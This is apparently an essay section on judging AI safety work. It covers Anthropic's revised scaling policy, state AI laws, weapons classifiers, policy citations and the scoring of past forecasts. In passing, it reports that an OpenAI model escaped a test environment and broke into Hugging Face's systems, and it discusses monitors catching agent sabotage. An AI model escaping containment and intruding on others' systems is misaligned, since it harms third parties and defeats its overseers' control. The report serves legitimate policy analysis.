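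Anthropic offers the best evidence of a company acting on its framework and the clearest case of a company retreating from one. Under its policy, if a model crossed a capability threshold, the company had to introduce the stricter safeguards of the next "AI Safety Level". Level 3, for example, covered models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons.

In October 2024, after the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted four small breaches, according to the version history (Anthropic, 2026). For instance, it finished one round of tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of others. Publishing such minor faults is mild evidence that staff took the policy seriously. But Anthropic dealt with three of the four partly by rewriting the policy, and one change extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

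The same revision loosened an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces the clause's history through the footnotes. The 2023 policy let Anthropic relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version allowed this if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anyone who compared the two footnotes would have had a warning sixteen months before the main change.

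That change came in two steps in February 2026. Under the old rules, Anthropic had to make a positive case that it had controlled the risks of misalignment if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling out that a model had crossed it was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

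Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy raised the threshold to the point at which AI would double the pace of AI progress, and dropped the commitment to pause. It made stronger security against theft by foreign governments a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic would not necessarily follow alone. In exchange, the company promised regular Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals.

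Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite by assessing its own theory of change. In its view, the policy had led it to build better safeguards, encouraged rivals to adopt similar policies and helped shape early laws, but the thresholds had not created agreement about risk. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Longer studies finished only after stronger models had arrived. Federal action on safety had also been slow, and Anthropic thought one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards for future models.

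Williams and Freund add that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive measures or a pause. They disliked the rewrite at first but came to think honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep. They still worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers reacted more harshly, believing Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no company's safety promises are worth anything.

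Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR frame the 2023 proposal, also led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had committed itself to pausing.

The loosening is fairly strong evidence that voluntary frameworks would not stop a dangerous model. Suppose the leading adopter had a 20% chance of dropping its pause commitment by 2026 if such frameworks could stop a release, and a 60% chance if they could not. Someone who had thought both possibilities equally likely should now put the probability that the frameworks could stop a release at 25%. Someone who had read the footnotes already had reason to doubt the commitment, so they should change their mind less. Williams and Freund, for example, had never thought a pause likely.

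METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October 2026, which suggests the company is near its new threshold for automated research. Version 3.0 commits it to pursuing its published goals once it reaches that threshold. Observers can check whether it meets any of the expensive ones, a further test that may already have begun.

### From voluntary policies to state law

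The hope that frameworks would prepare the way for regulation has been much more fully realized. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework (Mondaq, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*). The law applies to companies with revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. A third state law, signed in Illinois in July 2026, adds yearly independent audits starting in 2028 (Mondaq, *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*).

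The California law refers to the voluntary policies in its findings, which state that the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice" but that not all of them reported enough (quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K*, 2026). In Befani's terms this is close to a smoking gun, because lawmakers would hardly have written it unless the voluntary frameworks had influenced them. It is weaker evidence for METR's contribution, since Anthropic and the British government had also promoted the idea.

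Comparing METR's five components with later documents reveals how much of the original idea survived.

| METR's component | Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | California's law |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Thresholds for the next capability level only | Developers must describe their own thresholds |
| Protections | Existing safeguards stay; many stronger ones are recommendations for the industry | Developers must describe their own safeguards |
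| Evaluation | A Risk Report every three to six months | Developers must publish risk assessments with each new model |
| Response | No commitment to pause, though the company may choose to | No duty to pause |
| Accountability | Yearly outside check of procedures; outside review of Risk Reports only in special cases | Developers must follow their own framework and justify major changes |

The law can make a company keep its promises, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation according to National Law Review's *Client Alert* (2026), but the company decides what to promise. Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which is the best starting point for learning what the state can enforce. OpenAI likewise wrote a Frontier Governance Framework to match the three state laws, and released it on the day the Illinois House passed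 its bill.

The law also means that publishing a framework no longer reveals anything about a large developer's attitude to safety. Before 2026 it revealed at least a little, but publication is now mandatory, so observers should look at what the frameworks contain and whether companies follow them.

An observer in late 2026 could reasonably conclude that METR's strategy had helped to produce transparency laws but not a reliable brake. Whether that makes the work well directed depends on what would have happened otherwise and on whether the laws grow stronger. California might have passed some transparency law without any voluntary frameworks to copy, though probably a later or vaguer one. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would require published safety plans and regular outside evaluation, and would let a judge halt a model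 that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. No federal proposal had become law as of November 2026, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview.

### Classifiers that block help with weapons

Anthropic's classifiers are a technical example with a clear paper trail. They are separate AI models that read what users ask and what the main model answers, looking for help with weapons. In October 2024 the company published a plan with four layers of defence:

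1. Access controls would let vetted users, such as safety testers, work with different safeguards from the public.
2. Classifiers would score requests and answers in real time. They would update the score as the main model wrote, without waiting for the complete answer.
3. A slower system would have a cheap model scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model.
4. Staff would look for new jailbreaks and quickly retrain the classifiers to catch them.

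Anthropic activated its Level 3 safeguards, including classifiers on inputs and outputs, in May 2025. In February 2026 it reported that it had kept improving them and that some other companies had built similar classifiers. Version 3.0 then listed classifiers among the protections that Anthropic would maintain regardless of what its competitors did.

These documents establish routine use and support the claim that the framework changed a decision, since Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply. There is less evidence that Anthropic kept the classifiers when they were costly, because it describes the cost of its Level 3 safeguards as reasonable. In the same rewrite, it kept the affordable safeguards and gave up the commitment that could have stopped a product. The classifiers' survival is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if they became a serious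 commercial burden.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in looking careful. A company worried about bad press might have built the classifiers even without a framework. An outside team that had published research on classifiers would need to show that Anthropic's engineers had used its results before claiming the case as its own success. The team could ask the engineers which papers they worked from, or look for its own training method or test data in Anthropic's technical reports.

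Uptake also leaves open whether the classifiers work. To find that out, somebody has to attack them, preferably somebody whom Anthropic does not employ.

### Counting citations in policy documents

Researchers who hope to influence governments can search for their papers in Overton, a large index of policy documents, but they will probably find nothing. *Science cited in policy documents* (2024) matched about 18 million papers from 2010 to 2019 with the index and found that policy documents had cited only 3.9% of them. The share was 0.93% in mathematics and computer science, compared with 12.34% in the social sciences and humanities. Older papers were more likely to have been cited, with a share of 6.47% for papers from 2010 and 0.78% for those from 2019.

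Policy documents cite so few safety papers that the lack of a citation is almost no evidence that a paper is useless. If they eventually cite 3% of useful papers and 1% of useless ones, a citation triples the odds that a paper is useful, while the lack of one reduces them by about 2%.

*A study of four types of citation pathways between research articles and AI policy documents* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,963 documents and more than 1.6 million links to research. About 6% of the links were direct, according to Information Matters' *How Does Scientific Research Influence Policymaking?* (2025). In the rest, the policy document cited another policy document that had cited the research. One widely cited report can therefore give an article hundreds of links, even if nobody who wrote the later documents read the article.

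*Mapping science in artificial intelligence policy development* (Cabral and Salles-Filho, 2024) found that AI policy documents mostly cite prestigious journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Much AI safety research appears as preprints, company reports and blog posts, which puts it at a disadvantage. The study covers AI research as a whole and gives no separate figure for safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has more than 1,100 references and marks those with industry ties. For a rough comparison, a team could count how often the report cites work like the team's own, and check whether the report relies on that work for a conclusion or merely lists it.

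Citation counts also miss a lot of uptake. Overton calls policy citations "one narrow measure of evidence use" and notes that documents often cite a blog post or news story about research. It also counts reports by think tanks, which cannot make policy, as policy documents. A citation may therefore reflect attention only from the people who write such documents, not from policymakers, as *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) acknowledges. METR's framework proposal was a web page, and the finding in California's law names no author, so a citation count could easily be zero for an idea that three states have written into law.

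### Other reasons for adopting safety work

Companies adopt research that improves their products, and Delaney and colleagues warn that some safety research also makes AI systems more capable. The commercial success of RLHF suggests that companies would want such work even if it did nothing for safety. A team can ask whether a developer with no interest in safety would have adopted its method. If so, or if the company was already building its own version, adoption has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it is little evidence of whether the work helps safety.

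A company that wants only the reputation that comes with a safety measure can adopt its name and leave out the demanding parts, as many developers did with frontier safety frameworks. Evaluators can detect this by listing the parts of the original proposal before reading the company's version, then checking each one, starting with the most demanding. If the table above had recorded only whether each company has a framework, every company would have passed.

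Governments, and companies that lobby them, respond to events. OpenAI opposed California's attempt at AI safety legislation in 2024, but in August 2026 it asked the state to strengthen SB 53, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports. Earlier that summer, one of OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI asked for a rule that developers monitor models during training and testing for break-ins at other organisations. Because the request matches the incident so closely, a group that had spent two years campaigning for generally stronger laws would deserve little credit for it. A group that had drafted that rule before the incident would deserve more, especially if OpenAI had used its wording.

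Governments can drop recommendations just as quickly after an election. The 2024 plan that relied on voluntary commitments lost much of its political support when a new American administration took office, and Anthropic cites the same shift in priorities as one reason for rewriting its policy. When this happens, a policy team learns that its strategy was politically fragile, but very little about whether its recommendations would have reduced the risk.

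### Sound work that nobody has taken up

A funder who rewards only uptake will favour work that companies already want. This would exclude much of the work that most needs charitable money, since companies have little reason to pay for research that might delay their products.

Some research is too early for anyone to use. The think tank RAND has described a level of security, called SL5, meant to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing an AI model. RAND says nobody can currently achieve it and that it will probably require help from national security agencies. Researchers working towards SL5 could not have pointed to any company using their results in 2024 or 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had launched its own "moonshot" research projects on unprecedented levels of security. If those projects draw on the earlier research, a funder who stopped funding it in 2025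 for lack of uptake would have made a mistake.

Companies are also likely to resist advocacy for rules that would cost them money. An organisation that judged California's 2024 legislative campaign by whether OpenAI supported it would have concluded that the campaign was failing, but a year later the state had a law, and by 2026 OpenAI wanted a stronger one. Companies also oppose badly designed rules, so their resistance is not evidence of merit either.

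A lack of uptake is weaker evidence of misdirection when uptake was unlikely anyway. Suppose a testing tool has a 20% chance of being misdirected, and companies would adopt 60% of useful tools and 20% of misdirected ones within a year. If no company adopts the tool in that time, the probability that it is misdirected rises to 33%. A campaign to force companies to delay releases might have a 5% chance of succeeding within a year if it is useful and a 3% chance if it is misdirected. From the same 20% starting point, failure raises the probability of misdirection only to 20.3%, so the campaigners need some other way to tell whether they are right.

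Any team can explain away a lack of users by saying that its work is ahead of its time, so teams should write down their expectations before they start. A theoretical group might write that no company will use its results before 2029, but that two other research groups should be building on them by the end of 2027. An advocacy group might name the legislators it expects to sponsor its proposal and the companies it expects to oppose it.

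## Scoring past strategic predictions

Once the dates in a team's written predictions have passed, someone can score the predictions. The score is evidence about the judgement of the people who chose the strategy, which matters because they also make choices that nobody can test yet. Writing ten good questions takes about half a day, but scoring a public figure's old statements can take a week or more because few people phrase their views as questions that can be scored.

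### Turning a belief into questions

Many people in AI safety believe something like "monitoring AI agents inside companies will prevent disasters." Nobody can score this as right or wrong, because it has no date and people can disagree about what counts as monitoring or preventing. A team can split the belief into parts and write a question for each. The thresholds below are invented.

| Part of the belief | Question | When the question is void |
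|---|---|---|
| Companies will monitor thoroughly | By 31 December 2027, will outside evaluators have reported that at least two of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI monitor 90% of what their internal agents do? | Never; no report counts as "no" |
| Monitors will catch sabotage | In the largest public test of 2027, will the best monitor catch at least 90% of the sabotage attempts? | Nobody runs a public test |
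| Monitoring will prevent harm | If the first answer is "yes", will one of those companies document a case by 31 December 2028 in which a monitor stopped an agent before it did damage? | The first answer is "no" |

Each question needs a named actor, an action, a date, a source of evidence and a person who decides the answer. It also needs a rule for what happens if the evidence disappears. In a 2025 survey analysed by the research group Epoch AI, people forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings for four kinds of risk. OpenAI then dropped one of them, persuasion, from its framework, so the organisers could not score that question.

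Small differences in wording can greatly change a forecast. FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* asked whether 250 parliamentarians would be listed as supporters of the campaign group ControlAI by the end of 2028. ControlAI claimed more than 155 supporters in Britain and Canada, but only 120 to 130 were sitting members listed by name, as the question required. FutureSearch's system put the chance of reaching 250 without the donor's money at 39%. A general-purpose AI agent that accepted the claimed total put it at 55%.

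The worst questions let the person who asked them decide the answer subjectively. One on the prediction site Manifold, *In 2025, will I believe that aligning automated AI research AI...*, is about whether that work should be the field's focus. This is a real strategic choice, but the question resolves on what its author believes at the time. Another, *In 2025, what 2019-2022 work of AI safety will I think was...*, is about which work was most significant, and it resolves by a criterion described in the question as very subjective. Such questions can show how opinion has changed, but that opinion may be wrong.

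A team should also prefer questions whose answers would change its plans. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. A team can do the same with a critic, starting from the assumptions it put dates on when it wrote out its route to impact.

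### "If companies adopt this, then..."

Strategic beliefs are usually conditional. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that a 20% forecast of an event gives decision-makers little information about whether their actions would change that probability. They recommend asking how the forecast differs under different choices.

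A conditional forecast can be accurate without showing cause and effect. In a hypothetical industry where half of all companies are careful, 80% of careful companies and 20% of careless ones adopt a safety measure that has no effect. Careful companies have a 10% chance of a serious incident, and careless ones have a 30% chance. An excellent forecaster would then give adopters a 14% chance of an incident and non-adopters a 26% chance. A reader who took this difference as the measure's effect would wrongly conclude that it nearly halves the risk.

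When a team or funder controls the decision, choosing at random solves this problem. A funder with ten equally good applicants and money for five could draw lots, and the forecasts for funded and unfunded applicants would then differ only because of the money. Nobody can assign safety measures to AI companies by lottery, so forecasters should at least explain why a company might adopt a measure and whether that reason would affect the outcome anyway. FutureSearch instructed its system to treat each donation as the donor's decision, because AI agents otherwise tend to base the forecast on a world where the project happens to be well funded, and such a project is probably better in other ways too.

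Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* describes an attempt to choose research projects with conditional forecasts. In autumn 2025 Geodesic, a safety start-up, listed nine possible projects for a training programme in Cambridge. It invited the public to bet on how each would turn out if chosen, and planned to pick the best-rated project in each of three groups. A reader asked whether it would choose some projects at random, and Geodesic said no. It argued that the usual distortions should be small because the options were similar and the mentors were also betting. This argument is reasonable for nine similar projects, but not for a question about which companies adopt a safety measure.

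The scheme also shows how few scores conditional questions produce. People could make 45 forecasts, one for each of five outcomes for nine projects, but the 30 about rejected projects can never be scored. The outcomes were signs of attention, such as 50 upvotes on LessWrong, acceptance at a leading conference or ten citations within a year, and a misdirected project could achieve all of them.

### Collecting old statements fairly

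Few people in AI safety have a list of dated forecasts, so a scorer usually has to extract them from essays and interviews. The scorer's main risk is noticing the memorable mistakes and forgetting the rest. A fair procedure fixes the selection before anyone looks up what happened:

1. Choose the documents by a rule, such as everything the person published about AI strategy between 2020 and 2023.
2. Have two people separately extract every claim about the future, including dull ones.
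3. Turn each claim into a question, and agree on what probability words such as "probably" will stand for.
4. Give the questions to a grader who doesn't know who made the claims.
5. Publish the full list, including the claims that were too vague to grade.

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a 2022 essay by Ben Garfinkel, shows why the first two steps matter. Eliezer Yudkowsky did much to develop and popularise the argument that AI could kill everyone. Garfinkel listed past views of Yudkowsky's that seemed dramatic and overconfident. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to cause extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his small team would probably build AI beyond human level around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate he imagined a few programmers in a basement creating an AI that rapidly improved itself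 with little computing power.

Garfinkel said that he had cherry-picked these examples and that a fuller survey would look better for Yudkowsky. He later explained in the discussion of the essay that he had formed a poor impression while reading old documents, then used the examples that came to mind. The list is therefore good evidence that Yudkowsky has made some large errors, but it isn't evidence of how often he was wrong. A critic could write a similar essay about someone who got 90 out of 100 bold predictions right by discussing only the ten that failed.

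Richard Ngo replied that most people escape such criticism only because they never made a big claim. He added that some people state the view their own reasoning leads to, while others first adjust for what everyone else thinks. The first group will look more overconfident even if their reasoning is better, so the scorer should record which kind of view a statement expresses. For example, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, published a model that pointed to superhuman AI coders by December 2028, but his own median date was 2030. He now thinks 2030 looks closer to right, so his grade depends on which date the scorer uses.

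### Calculating a Brier score

The Brier score measures how far a stated probability was from what happened:

(p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability of the event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident but wrong forecast scores 1, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. The score for several questions is the average of their individual scores.

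The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large 2022 forecasting study, provides real examples. Its participants were domain experts and "superforecasters", people with proven records of accurate forecasting. The table shows the probability each group gave to four levels of performance that AI systems later reached. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU tests knowledge of many subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

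| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Experts' score | Superforecasters' probability | Superforecasters' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result on MATH | 21.4% | 0.62 | 9.3% | 0.82 |
| Result on MMLU | 25% | 0.56 | 7.2% | 0.86 |
| Result on QuALITY | 43.5% | 0.32 | 20.1% | 0.64 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Average | 24.6% | 0.58 | 9.7% | 0.82 |

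For MATH, the experts' score is (1 − 0.214)² = 0.62 and the superforecasters' is (1 − 0.093)² = 0.82. Both groups did worse on all four questions than someone who answered 50% to each one.

Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Claiming certainty would give a worse expected score of 0.30.

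The score does not adjust for difficulty. A person who gives a 1% chance to each of a hundred disasters that never happen will score almost zero, which is nearly perfect, while someone who forecasts more uncertain questions will score worse, however skilled they are. Scores are comparable only when people answer the same questions, or when the scorer calculates what a simple rule, such as always predicting that nothing will change, would have scored on each set of questions.

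### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose two people answer the same questions, and one has an average Brier score 0.05 lower than the other. That would be a useful advantage if it reflected skill, but the difference between their scores will vary from question to question. If the standard deviation of that difference is 0.25, the standard error of the average difference is 0.25 divided by the square root of the number of questions.

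| Independent questions | Uncertainty in the average gap (standard error) | A gap of 0.05 is this many times the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.079 | 0.6 |
| 38 | 0.041 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 0.018 | 2.8 |

A difference in scores usually counts as real if it is at least about twice its uncertainty. For a gap of 0.05, meeting that standard takes 100 questions. A comparison of that size will still miss a true gap of 0.05 about half the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it takes nearly 200 questions.

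Those figures assume that the questions are independent, but questions about AI rarely are. If AI improves faster than expected, scores on maths, coding and reading tests all rise together, and forecasters who expected fast progress do better on all of them. When every pair of questions has a correlation of r, n questions are equivalent to only n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 questions are equivalent to about 9 independent ones, and adding more questions can't raise that number above 10.

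The remedy is to spread the questions over subjects whose outcomes are uncorrelated. A record of 100 questions, with five on each of 20 unrelated subjects and a correlation of 0.5 within each subject, provides about as much information as 33 independent questions. For a safety strategist, those subjects could include AI capabilities, company decisions, legislation, public opinion and the results of particular experiments.

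### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the tournament's 169 participants answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the scores.

Experts and superforecasters both badly underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, where the experts were further off. For example, machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million tonnes and the median expert 0.60 million.

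Overall, the two kinds of forecaster were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants could not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other continuing the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, where such rules do well. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule. A safety team that wants to forecast next year's benchmark scores should therefore start by extending the current trend, then ask several people instead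 of looking for one expert.

The organisers also found that people who were accurate about the near future did not share a view of long-term risk. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero.

The experts were clearly better on the four AI results, so someone worried about AI could fairly object that the overall score mixes AI with subjects such as hydrogen prices. But all four results depended on the same surprise, so they are little more than one independent test. With only 38 questions in total, the tournament could also have missed a modest link between accuracy and views on risk.

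*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) found that four months of discussion barely moved either side of the argument over AI risk. Those strongly concerned about it made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, so their short-term scores were unlikely to settle the argument. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that human-level general AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

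### The 2025 AI forecasting survey

A newer survey asked 421 people, mostly followers of the website AI Digest, to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. They were more worried about AI than the tournament's superforecasters. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave such machines more than a 10% chance of causing an extremely bad outcome. Some respondents also gave a range they were 80% sure would contain the answer.

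| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
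| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall. The ranges contained the right answer about 77% of the time on average, close to the intended 80%. That average covers more than 900 ranges but only seven outcomes, so it is much weaker evidence of good calibration than it seems. Epoch AI also revised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, which doubled the error in the median forecast.

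People did worse at predicting AI's effects on the world. They underestimated revenue by nearly half and overestimated public concern threefold. Part of the revenue error arose because the question gave a starting figure that was months out of date. But even someone who had used the right figure and tripled it would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time.

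People who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later predicted benchmark scores with almost the same accuracy. The survey therefore does little to help a funder choose between strategies that assume different timelines. One reason is that people can agree about next year's scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Ajeya Cotra, whose warnings about measuring risk appear earlier, ranked third of the 421 respondents. That is some evidence of skill, but ten scored questions with closely related answers aren't enough to distinguish an excellent forecaster from a good one who was lucky.

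### AI 2027 and its own grades

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a scenario with specific dates in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent. It describes a single path and gives no probability for most of its events, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. Its writers instead estimate how fast real events are progressing compared with the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast.

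The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. The predicted top score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 was 85%, but the actual top score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

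The figure of 65% depends on several choices. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions concerned computing power, so the writers averaged within categories before combining them. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the project's original model, but at 0.66 times the pace shown in its published graph, which contained an error. Grouping related predictions is sound practice, and the writers' choice of the lower average makes their grade more credible.

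In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to roughly 70–90%. Part of the increase may come from changes to the list of predictions rather than from faster AI progress. The update removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the SWE-bench miss, and the computing predictions for late 2025, which had mostly been on schedule. It also began to estimate separately how much public models and companies' internal models were speeding up research. Determining whether progress has accelerated would require grading both dates on the same list.

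AI's effect on the speed of research is the hardest item to grade. After publishing the scenario, the writers lowered their estimate of how much AI had been speeding up research in early 2025. The AI Futures Project says this arguably makes its grade for the prediction too harsh, because the speedup grew during 2025, though from a lower level than the writers had thought. But the scenario included a specific level, and readers relied on it, so a scorer should count the error and report the growth rate separately.

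The scenario's largest quantitative error was about public attention to AI. The writers wondered whether they had picked a poor measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year before. A commenter replied that people who work on AI mostly hear from others who care about it, so the survey figure was more reliable than the writers' impression. The writers largely accepted this. They also considered leaving the item out because public attention doesn't affect how fast AI improves. Leaving it out would be right when grading their AI timelines, but a campaign group that had planned around growing public alarm would need to know about the error.

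The scenario's political predictions were less accurate than its technological ones. It predicted that in mid-2026 the Chinese government would bring its AI companies together and prioritize acquiring computing power, and that the leading American company would become secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. By August, the writers saw no sign of these changes in China and did not think Anthropic or OpenAI had reached that level of security.

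### A scorecard for Leopold Aschenbrenner

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that influenced many people's views on AI strategy. It predicted human-level general AI by 2027, trillion-dollar computing clusters and an arms race between the United States and China. For a March 2026 post, *How did Leopold do*, Jamie Harris had Claude extract the essay's main claims and check them against online evidence. Google's Gemini then criticised the results twice.

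The scorecard listed revenue as the clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had predicted an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the best figure the analysis found was $60 billion. A reader correctly objected that this was within a factor of two and that the deadline was still months away. At the rate the three companies in the 2025 survey grew that year, revenue would rise from $60 billion to $100 billion in about four months, close to the deadline. The fair grade in March was "not yet due". Harris agreed that the rating seemed harsh and softened the wording.

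Another reader made a live scorecard with three claims on track, one wrong and two open. "On track" is the grader's forecast, so those three claims shouldn't count toward an accuracy score until their dates pass. The claim marked wrong was that openly available models would fade. At the time, the best of them were about three to six months behind the leading private models. That refutes the claim if "fade" meant disappear, but perhaps not if it meant fall behind. If the grader had decided beforehand that fading meant a gap of more than a year, few would dispute the verdict.

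The scorecard's most serious problem was how it weighted the claims. One commenter pointed out that much of the essay's advice depended on an arms race with China and that the first version had underemphasised this claim. The commenter saw no sign of such a race. Another thought Chinese companies had become much more competitive, which partly supported Aschenbrenner, but found little evidence of a large state-backed push. Harris then added a section on China. A grader who had first identified the claims behind the essay's recommendations would probably have put the arms race at the top.

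*Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Dubach, 2026) counts eight confirmed predictions about technology and infrastructure and eight falsified ones about politics and the economy. These totals depend on how finely the grader divides the claims, so they don't show that Aschenbrenner was right half the time. For instance, Dubach lists the prediction that electricity would be the main constraint separately from the prediction that American gas would power AI, although the second partly follows from the first. One of the confirmations is itself a forecast, the chip company AMD's estimate that its market will reach $1 trillion.

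Still, the division between technology and politics is similar to the one in *AI 2027*. Dubach suggests that a single detailed story works well for quantities that follow regular trends, such as spending on computing, and badly for elections and political coalitions. That reading is plausible, but it is based on only two scenarios, written by people with similar views.

### Does forecasting skill carry over to choosing safety work?

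None of these records directly measures whether someone can tell useful safety work from useless work, which is what a funder most wants to know. There is good reason to expect some connection, because many safety strategies depend on when AI will reach certain abilities. Paul Christiano's misjudgement of model sizes, for instance, made an early start on human feedback look more valuable than it was. Good forecasters also have habits that should help with any judgement, such as checking how often similar things have happened and changing their minds when they see new evidence. The tournament's participants beat the public on a wide range of subjects, which suggests that some of their skill is general.

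But choosing safety work also requires judging what companies and governments will do and whether a method will work, and the records are weaker on those questions. The survey respondents predicted benchmarks better than revenue or public opinion, and both scenarios were more accurate about technology than about politics. A person can also predict progress accurately without knowing which actions would make it safer.

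The closest measurements come from predicting research results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked researchers with relevant experience which of two competing research ideas had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Alignment was one of the five topics. Five people judged each pair, and their majority vote was right on 48.9% of 45 pairs, no better than chance. Counting only the most accurate person on each topic raised this to 60%, but those people were chosen by their results on the same pairs, so part of the improvement was luck.

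An AI system that Wen and colleagues had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs judged 64.4% of the 45 pairs correctly. That is only seven more correct answers than the experts gave, but the system also scored 77% on a larger test of 1,585 pairs. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a small model reached 77.1% after similar training. It therefore seems that AI systems can learn to judge research ideas from thousands of examples with known results, and that experts do not automatically learn to do so by working in a field.

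This is discouraging for anyone who relies on expert intuition about safety research. The experts in Wen and colleagues' study even had an easier task in one important way, because they had to predict which method would score higher, while a safety funder has to predict whether a higher score would reduce any risk. But the experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair, and published comparisons leave out most of the plainly bad ideas that an experienced researcher would reject.

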